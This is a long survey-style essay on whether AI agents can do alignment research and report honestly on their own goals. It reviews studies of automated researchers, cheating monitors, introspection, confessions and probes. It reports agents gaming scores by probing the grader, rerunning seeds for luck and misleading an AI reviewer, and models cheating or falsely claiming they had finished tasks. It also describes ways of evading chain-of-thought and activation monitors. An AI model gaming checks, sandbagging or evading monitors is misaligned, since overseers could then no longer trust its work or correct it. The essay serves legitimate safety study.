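How well people can check an AI's alignment research depends on the type of research. A formal result comes with a proof that a simple program can check. Empirical research makes predictions that other people can test by repeating the experiment, and Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work. Conceptual research addresses questions such as whether good behaviour in tests is a reason to expect good behaviour from a system that nobody can switch off. People check answers to these questions mainly by thinking about them, which Carlsmith considers a weak check. He would automate the formal and empirical research first, and use a great deal of it to test and improve the methods for judging conceptual research.

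Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that the empirical work is so easy to separate. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they ask what could go wrong even if the AI doing the research is not deceptive. An AI agent that looks for bad behaviour in another model has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situation to put the model in, and how to interpret the model's response. Someone then has to decide what the results imply about a more capable model in a different situation. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "fuzzy" because they have no clear standard of success, and argue that human judgement of many of them is systematically wrong.

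Other sciences have survived poor judgement because later experiments exposed it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime. But if alignment researchers wrongly conclude that a system is safe, a company may release it before anyone finds the error.

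### Training against a judge who makes mistakes

Yudkowsky asked Clymer how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train a system to give them good ones. Bowkis and colleagues describe how the attempt would go wrong even with an honest system. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose 20 of every 100 research papers by an untrained system contain a serious error, and reviewers notice 15 of them. If training removes only the errors they notice, 5 papers in 100 will still be wrong, and reviewers will find nothing wrong with any of the 100. The research has improved, but the reviewers' approval no longer helps them find the remaining errors.

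AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for deception and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who thought of this problem could easily correct it. Reviewers would also have more to read and less time for each paper.

Even if every paper were correct, people could combine them wrongly. Ten papers might each support the conclusion that the next system is safe while all relying on the same unproved theory of how models behave. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be a greater problem when AI agents do the research, because the agents share training data and often the same neural network. Asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

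Carlsmith answers part of this by arguing that the same difficulties hold back the automation of other work. A company that wants AI systems to do medical research, or to improve AI itself, also has to check whether the results are right, so it has a commercial reason to improve its methods of checking. He admits that this is only limited comfort. Mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and methods developed for science in general could arrive too late to help with alignment. Capability research is also easier to check, because developers can measure whether a new model solves more problems.

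Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to avoid training on flawed human judgement. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. For instance, an agent might become good at designing new honesty tests by learning to predict the results of existing ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Alternatively, people could break a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate does. Some of these would still be difficult, and the researchers think no present method works well for the last step, which is to combine many uncertain findings that share assumptions.

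### Buying work that the buyer could not do

John Wentworth objects that people who outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves will usually get poor results, whether they give it to human experts or to AI. In the discussion of his post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Jonathan Paulson replied that this proves too much, since most office jobs consist of this kind of outsourced thinking and no single person could design an iPhone or a modern airliner. Paulson thinks such outsourcing works because people can often be confident that work is correct without being able to do it.

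Wentworth thinks instead that when outsourcing succeeds, it is usually because the buyer could have done the work, wants only to impress other people who cannot judge it, or is buying something so standard that it needs little new thought. He says placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work. His uncle, who runs a septic-tank business, hired someone to write a simple program to track customers and got a mess. Another participant, Simon Fischer, objected that you don't have to be a programmer to see that a program is slow and full of faults. Wentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed, but had no way to tell a competent programmer from an incompetent one before paying.

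A participant called DirectedEvolution suggested that buyers don't need expertise if they can check the result. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the Moon without knowing how to build a rocket, because anyone could have seen whether they landed and came back. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, although one was possible, because nobody then had a standard method for testing whether a medicine worked. DirectedEvolution accepted that alignment is currently more like the vaccine. If people had no way to verify a solution, they couldn't trust one from a human researcher either.

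Wentworth replied that human expertise can grow. The better people understand alignment, the more of the work they can judge and therefore hand over.

Both sides therefore accept that outsourcing can work when success is easy to see. In the successful examples, the buyer could also survive a failure. Wentworth's uncle can replace his program, and a failed Moon landing would have been a tragedy for the crew but not for everyone else. A method for controlling a superintelligence, however, might fail for the first time when nobody could replace it. People who want to outsource the research need tests that show failure before then, and the main experiments so far use problems for which such tests already exist.

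### Nine copies of a model and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study from April 2026, gave AI agents an open problem in alignment research. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, a problem Burns and colleagues had studied in 2023. As in the 2023 study, each method was scored by the share of the performance gap it closed between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers.

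The researchers were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. They could share findings and code, and send results to a separate computer that returned a score. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the human authors spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

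The size of that lead depends partly on how Wen and colleagues set up the comparison. The two people adjusted known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods to the test data. Results on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, about double the human score on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. The experimenters adjusted the settings of both methods for the new tasks but did not change the methods themselves.

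When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the result improved by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. If the report is right, the trial did not test the method that reached 0.97. Both models in the main experiment were small, with half a billion and four billion parameters. The researchers also found that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the particular models and data they were working with.

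The agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was right.
- Some trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance and kept the luckiest.
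- Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which told them the correct answer.

Wen and colleagues did not predict any of these tricks. When they fixed some weaknesses, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

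An automatic score made these results possible. The agents could learn within hours whether an idea worked, without having to convince a human judge. But the computer could calculate the score only because the experimenters had the correct answers, and people who supervise a superintelligence will not have them for the questions that matter most. Wen and colleagues hope that a method developed on questions with known answers will also work on questions without them, and that developers could then use it to train agents for research that has no score. The weak result on code and the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 show that a method may not carry over even from one scored task to another.

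### Ten failures that already had tests

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents tried to correct bad behaviour in models. The study covered ten failures that public tests could already measure. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and used the score to choose what to try next. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

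For each test, the score was

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares for three to five tests. This kind of average multiplies the shares together, so a method that failed to improve one of the tests scored zero overall. The table gives the best result for each failure.

| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to remove | Share of gap closed |
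|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answering a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it should not | 57% |
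| Power seeking | Taking harmful or secret actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The methods transferred better than those in the April study. For all ten failures, the top method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements held on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements also mostly held in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations and talks to the model being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor and also judged the conversations, so a Claude model was evaluating the results of research by other Claude models.

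Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but according to the web version of their report, this check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall could have been chance, but if rises and falls had been equally likely, the probability of ten falls in ten independent cases would have been about one in a thousand. The cases are not fully independent, because some began with the same model, but the pattern suggests a real decline. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the paper, claimed that the methods preserved general ability. The later version adds "largely" to that claim and drops "reliably" from the title.

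Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents overtook the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the human researchers, but the agents' average includes only their best methods, while the human average includes every proposal. The agents' best method did about 20% better than the best human proposal.

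The part of the study closest to Good's proposal used a weaker model to correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5's task was to reduce all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could choose only the training data. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 datasets, and the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. Anthropic's full training closed 72% of the gap in the released version of Opus 4.8.

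The difference in ability was small, 156 against 158 on a general capability index, so the experiment tests one very short step in a chain of successors. Sonnet 5 also used the audit to choose its data, so the final score came from the same kind of test it had been optimising for. Its best set had only about 2,400 examples, far fewer than published training methods use. Perhaps good behaviour is easy to teach a model that has already learned so much, or perhaps 2,400 examples are enough to teach a model what the audit rewards, and the score cannot show which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues say the result does not directly apply to alignment overall, and they did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

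### Choosing what to measure

In both of Anthropic's studies, people chose the problem and the tests before the agents began. Wen and colleagues think designing such tests will now limit progress more than thinking of new methods will. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to improve when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it.

*Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), examined whether agents can do that part of the job. The researchers asked Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 to create tests of how well AI agents do research. Muse Spark revised each test up to ten times, using criticism from an AI judge and the test scores of both Muse Spark and a weaker model, Muse Glimmer. A useful test has to be valid and hard enough to reveal what current models cannot do.

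When the agent worked alone, it produced a test that was too easy to measure much, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. Opus 5 scored 83.1 when a person gave the agent a one-sentence instruction to test whether a model can tell if a reply to a scientific reviewer answers the criticism. Its score fell to 65.9 when a person instead wrote a detailed plan and selected the source material. People also helped with a different test on which the agent had stopped making progress. Muse Spark's own score was 64.2 after they gave three instructions about how to build that test, compared with 88.1 when the agent continued unaided.

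Chen and colleagues had found that their agents did no better or worse when given a human idea to start from, comparing 30 runs with one and 30 without. The two results are compatible because Chen's agents already had a score for judging which ideas worked, while Meta's agent had to decide what was worth scoring. The Meta result comes from very few runs, and the agent worked entirely alone in only one of them. The detailed plans also came with better source material as well as better instructions. Li and colleagues also expect the results to change as models improve.

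The experiment also shows why a score alone is not enough to judge a test. The AI judge found that one set of questions gave away its own answers and that the agent had cited a source without retrieving the relevant chapter. It rejected another version that looked suitably difficult but asked for something infeasible. However, the judge was the same model as the agent, so the two may have overlooked the same faults.

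### Looking for cheating in the records

Agents that understand the rules can still break them. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested agents that train other models, and all of them showed they knew not to train on the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max still gamed one of the tests with three of the four models it was training. Bowkis and colleagues cite similar figures from the companies that develop the agents. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

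Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods their agents had proposed and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent submitted the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it wrote training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved each method. Some cases fell into more than one category. The paper does not report any of the 39 among its methods. The figure is low partly because the agents were open about what they were doing, often writing down in their reasoning what they were about to do. Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

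Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had done the research, was also the monitor that confirmed these cases, and it may have missed others. Li and colleagues measured how well models find cheating in research records that are known to contain it. Agents had cheated unprompted in 41 of the 169 records, and the experimenters had inserted cheating into the other 128. A typical record contained 264 commands and more than a million characters, and the monitor had to identify the one command that was the cheat.

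They scored each monitor with a measure called F1, which combines the share of cheating commands the monitor found with the share of commands it flagged that were really cheating. A monitor that found 60% of the cheating commands and was right about 70% of those it flagged would score about 65 out of 100. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88. This score is not the share of dishonest research that the monitor would catch, because noticing that something is wrong in a record is easier than identifying the exact command. Still, people cannot assume that an AI monitor has found everything, and few will read a million characters to check.

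### If the researcher is deceptive

All of these agents cheated to get a better score, and their makers could look for the places where a score was vulnerable. A deceptive AI doing the research might instead try to make the research fail. Carlsmith lists two ways it could do this. It could sabotage the work it hands over, or it could deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

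Deception weakens the evidence from an AI's research process more than the evidence from its output, because a deceptive AI would want its overseers to see a good record and apparently careful reasoning. Reviewers still have to examine the output more strictly, since the AI can deliberately make the kinds of errors they tend to miss. How much of the output people can still use depends on the type of research. A valid proof is valid whoever found it. People can repeat an experiment on computers the AI doesn't control, though they also have to ask which experiments it chose not to run. A conceptual argument that people can't fully follow is worth very little when its source may want to mislead them.

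An AI system that holds back on safety research is harder to detect than one that sabotages it, because holding back leaves no false result to find. If the system makes no progress on a method for reading its own aims, it may be holding back, or the problem may be hard. People could compare its safety work with its work on equally difficult problems that it has no reason to avoid, but they would have to judge which problems are equally difficult.

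The plan has one advantage over asking a superintelligence for help. Carlsmith points out that the AI researcher needs only to match the best human experts, so its overseers would not have to detect sabotage by something far cleverer than they are. They could also have other experts examine its work, as they would if they suspected a human colleague. This advantage lasts only while the researcher stays near human level, and its research is meant to make it safe to build systems beyond that level.

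## How well present models report on their own goals and faults

Asking an AI that does research whether it is holding back is useful only if it knows what it is doing and reports what it knows. A system could lack the first ability, like the swimmer Good remembered from school, who could swim but couldn't describe his stroke, or the second, like a witness who lies about what happened. Training a model to be honest does not help it report something it doesn't know about itself, so researchers test self-knowledge and candour in different ways.

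### Planting a thought

What a chatbot says about its inner workings is hard to check. Models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can write convincing descriptions of themselves whether or not they are true. An experimenter therefore needs to know what is happening inside the model without asking it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, first published by Anthropic in 2025, in which Lindsey did this by causing the internal state himself.

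As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average of those for the same request with many other words. This left a pattern that roughly represents the concept of bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. He added the pattern to the model's activations while it answered on some trials but not on others. The text was the same in both cases, so the model couldn't work out the right answer by reading it.

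Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own answer. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

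With those rates, a report of an injection is strong evidence that there was one, but a denial is weak evidence that there was none. A denial would lower a suspicion of 50% only to about 44%. Some denials were plainly wrong. For example, after Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", the model said that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that thoughts could be injected, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed.

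Another experiment tested what the model said about its own intentions. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had written it, and the model later said the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before that point, the model said it had meant the word. It apparently checked its earlier activations to decide whether it had meant the word, which is a form of self-knowledge. But the experiment also shows that a model can sincerely give a false account of its intentions.

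### Detection and false alarms in later experiments

Several groups repeated the experiment in 2026 on models that anyone can download. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Gemma 3 27B detected few injections until the researchers removed the part of its activations associated with refusing requests. It then detected most of them, with a modest rise in false alarms. The researchers' explanation is that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts. But later training also helps the model tell when an injection is present. The original network, before its developers had turned it into a chatbot, claimed to detect one about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

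Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model nearly always denied an injection, although its activations showed clear signs of detecting one. The signs faded in the last layers, just before the model produced its output. When first given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model reported many more injections. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found similar hidden signals in two larger models.

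Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, asked three smaller models to identify which of ten places in a text the researchers had altered, or answer "none". They found one small group of network components that affected whether the model reported a change, and another that helped it choose the place. When they reset the first group to its normal state, the model mostly answered "none", even on trials where the second group still carried the location. So registering a change and reporting it can depend on different parts of the network.

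| Experiment | Model | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, counting only correctly named concepts | 0 in 100 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B | 0.3%, or 39.9% with the document | 0.6 points higher with the document |
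| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 in 50 |
| Zou and colleagues | Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters | 44% to 66% named the right place (chance is 10%) | 11% to 37% |

Zero false alarms in 30 trials does not show that a model's false-alarm rate is close to zero, because a model with a true rate of 9% would still have about a 6% chance of raising none.

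Models are also much better at detecting an injection than at identifying the injected concept. The models Lederman and Mahowald tested named the right concept at most about 14% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong one, it said "apple" in 75% of cases, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual and then guess what it is. At one setting, an injection also made Qwen say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of those reports.

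In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that these models are observing their own states at all. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. The models often reported this as an injected thought, and they still couldn't tell injected thoughts from manipulated text when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third answer. Singh and colleagues think the models may only be reacting to anything irregular. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change is a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on that change.

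This dispute matters for Good's condition because a mechanism that detects irregularities could respond to an injected concept, which is a sudden disturbance, but not to an aim acquired in training, which would be present every time the model ran. A model could therefore do very well in all these experiments and still be unable to report what it is trying to achieve.

### Reporting habits that training produced

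Experiments on learned behaviour bear more directly on whether models can report their goals, and their results are mixed. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. It predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had learned from records of that behaviour, which suggests that it had some information about itself that the records lacked. Jan Betley and colleagues found that models that had learned to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure, though nobody had trained them to say so.

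Other apparent successes have simpler explanations. Models can sometimes estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how varied their word choices are. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites evidence that these estimates follow the style of the text the model has just written, which an outside reader could also see. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own tendencies with their behavior in matching situations, and found that the descriptions predicted the behavior poorly.

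Models also admit to faults they were never trained to have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four such traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If, for example, one in twenty of the traits an examiner asked about were real, and a model admitted to all of those and to 20% of the others, about four in five of its confessions would be false. An examiner therefore has to measure how often a model confesses falsely before giving its confessions much weight.

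### Rewarding a separate confession

A model may hide a fault it can detect, because training usually rewards answers that look good. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this incentive. After answering, the model receives a request for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and any doubts. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore earn one reward for the answer and another for admitting that it cheated.

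In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required number in brackets after each sentence, but the sentences were not the right length. It then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of faults it confessed to also depends on how often it broke instructions. Hypothetically, if it had broken them in 20% of cases, it would have confessed to 78% of its faults, but if it had broken them in 5%, it would have confessed to only 12%.

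OpenAI reports that most missed confessions came from confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. These are failures of self-knowledge, so rewarding honesty can't fix them directly. An independent reproduction with a much smaller model, of about 8 billion parameters, also found that confessions became more honest with training and depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. The confessions stayed honest when the model was told to conceal its faults, but not when it was explicitly jailbroken.

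Rewarding a model's report separately from its answer seems to matter more than having the model write a separate report. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a report that a model was prompted to write alongside its answer, without special training. The report mirrored the answer, so it gave little independent information about what the answer had left out.

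### Teaching models to disclose hidden objectives

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether a model trained to be honest about small mistakes would also be honest about hidden objectives. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether it had been right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret second objective and told it not to reveal that objective. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only one expensive airline.

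Before this training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted to one when it had one, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases when it didn't. Its F1 score, the measure Meta's researchers used to grade cheating monitors, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. Giving the model an innocent cover story to use if questioned made no difference in three of the four tasks.

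The training worked only under certain conditions. Training the model to admit mistakes that someone else had written into the conversation had much less effect than training it to admit mistakes it had learned to make itself. Li and colleagues also trained it on difficult questions to which it consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they rewarded it for admitting that this answer was wrong, its honesty about hidden objectives mostly disappeared, but much of that honesty returned when they trained it to say the answer was right, as it apparently believed.

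This result is a warning about training models to be honest about faults that people can't check well. Trainers will sometimes be wrong about what the model did or why. When they correct an honest report they mistake for a false one, they teach the model to repeat their beliefs instead of reporting its own.

The experiment also made honesty easier in two ways. The secret objective was written in the prompt, where the model could read it, whereas a model might pursue an aim from training without being able to describe it. Confessing also meant disobeying the order to keep the secret, and the training made the model less likely to obey its developers when a user's instructions conflicted with theirs. Its compliance in such conflicts fell from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

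*Introspection Adapters* (2026) deals with the first problem by training many models to have known behaviours, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that changes how a network behaves. The researchers trained a single adapter to make all these models describe their behaviour, then tested it on models they had held back. They could score the descriptions because they had trained the behaviours in themselves. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also puts its honesty training in an adapter, which developers switch off during the model's ordinary work so that the training cannot affect that work. Both methods still train on faults that people chose and knew how to create.

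### Faults that nobody can check

A model that admits every fault its judge could discover might have learned to be honest, or it might have learned to admit only the faults the judge could discover. Both habits earn the same reward on faults that people can check, so success on those faults cannot show which habit the model has learned.

OpenAI argues that honesty is easier for a model to learn than deception, because giving a truthful account with evidence takes less effort than inventing one that satisfies the judge. In one experiment, it deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to write answers that exploited the judge, and a stronger evaluator found that they got worse. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures. This is encouraging because the model reported faults that the weak judge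 missed.

A commenter on OpenAI's follow-up post, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, expects its argument to fail for more capable systems. A model can lie in its confession simply by saying that everything is fine. To catch the lie, the judge would have to find the fault in the answer, which it already could not do. The commenter accepts that confessions can help while models are bad at predicting which lies they can get away with.

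The objection is strongest for a deceptive system, which would have a reason to learn which faults the judge can't detect. The model in OpenAI's experiment had no known aim that a confession would threaten. A closer test would give a model such an aim, train its confessions with a judge that could detect only some of the resulting faults, and measure its honesty about the rest. Even this test would require the experimenters to know about every fault.

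### Recognising a test

A model that is honest in experiments may not be honest elsewhere if it can tell that it is in an experiment. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have given the test a higher probability of being a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. According to Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. It may have suspected tests more often than that, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

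A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. To see whether recognition changes behaviour, Anthropic suppressed patterns in a model's activations that the company associated with artificial situations. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, although suppressing a pattern can have other effects. Tests of whether models confess have the same weakness, since tasks designed to tempt a model into cheating may look like traps.

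Developers can make tests more realistic or reuse conversations with real users. But they cannot safely give a system a genuine chance to take control, and a system that understood its situation would know that.

### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives people something to check besides the answer and any confession the model makes. But the model writes the chain of thought too, and can leave out what influenced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the question. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their chains of thought. In another experiment, the correct option came first in every example, and models kept choosing the first option.

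OpenAI relies on its models' written reasoning to watch for misbehaviour. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that monitorability, the extent to which a model's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour, has decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. The news site Forkast reports that its score for this kind of control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

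When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people asked the model to evade monitoring. These tests don't show how often Astra would do so without being asked.

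OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Better behaviour could explain the drop, but so could less revealing reasoning, if the monitors relied on that reasoning. The model's actions remain visible, so the drop is still some evidence of improvement, though weaker than if monitorability had stayed the same.

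Models could also come to rely less on written reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's looped design, in which a network passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly and can do more work before writing anything. Several feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning, though they did not claim that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Confessions might still work after such a change, because OpenAI found that they worked when the model answered without writing out its reasoning, but people would lose a way to check them.

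### Reading activations instead of asking

OpenAI concludes that people need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. The most direct alternative is to measure its activations, since a measurement does not depend on what the model reports. The injection experiments show why this could help. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could see from the Qwen model's activations that it had detected an injection even when its answers denied one. In Lederman and Mahowald's models, some middle layers favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as much as usual on trials where the final answer was no.

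The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers record a model's activations while it tells the truth and while it lies, then fit a formula that separates the two sets. They can apply the formula to new answers without asking the model anything more. To deceive a probe, the model would have to control its activations as well as its words.

Models can already partly control their own activations. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word's activation pattern was weaker when he told them not to think about it, but it was still stronger than normal, so the measurement revealed the word. Outside attackers can hide a model's activity more effectively. In 2025 Luke Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers with access to a network could find inputs that made it misbehave while its activations looked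 harmless to the monitors.

A probe also needs examples of lies to learn from, which researchers mostly get by instructing a model to lie or by planting a falsehood. A lie that serves a goal the model acquired in training might look different inside the network. Li and colleagues point out that a probe can at best indicate that a model has a hidden objective, not what that objective is.

Some newer tools use a language model to translate activations into sentences, which could supply the missing content. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that a system can pass standard tests of these tools without access to the activations. A translator could score well by guessing from the surrounding text, without revealing anything new about the model, so its descriptions would need the same checking as the model's own reports.

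Researchers can improve such tests by planting secrets that nobody could guess from the text and seeing which tools find them. They can also compare what a model says about its own faults with readings of its activations. If a model denies a fault that its activations suggest it has, people have a specific reason to investigate, even if neither source is reliable alone. Agreement between the two is less informative, because a model may have an aim that it cannot describe and that no probe has been trained to detect.

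## The part models now play in their own safety assessments

Before releasing a model, a developer examines the model's reports about itself and its activations, but much of the other evidence comes from tests. AI models now invent many of the test situations, play the people in them, grade the results, search the records for problems and fix the software that runs the tests. These models often belong to the same family as the model being tested, and sometimes they are that model. A developer that doesn't trust a model's reports about itself may therefore still be relying on the judgment of a closely related model.

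The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. Anthropic describes the practice at length in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford sharply criticised what one of these cards described, but credited the company for disclosing details that he thinks most others would have withheld. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that card.

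### Inventing the situation and playing the user

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes automated audits run by a Claude model. In each audit, the Claude model started from one of 250 short prompts, invented a situation and wrote the instructions that the tested model would receive. It then played the user for dozens of turns and made up the output of any software tools the tested model tried to use.

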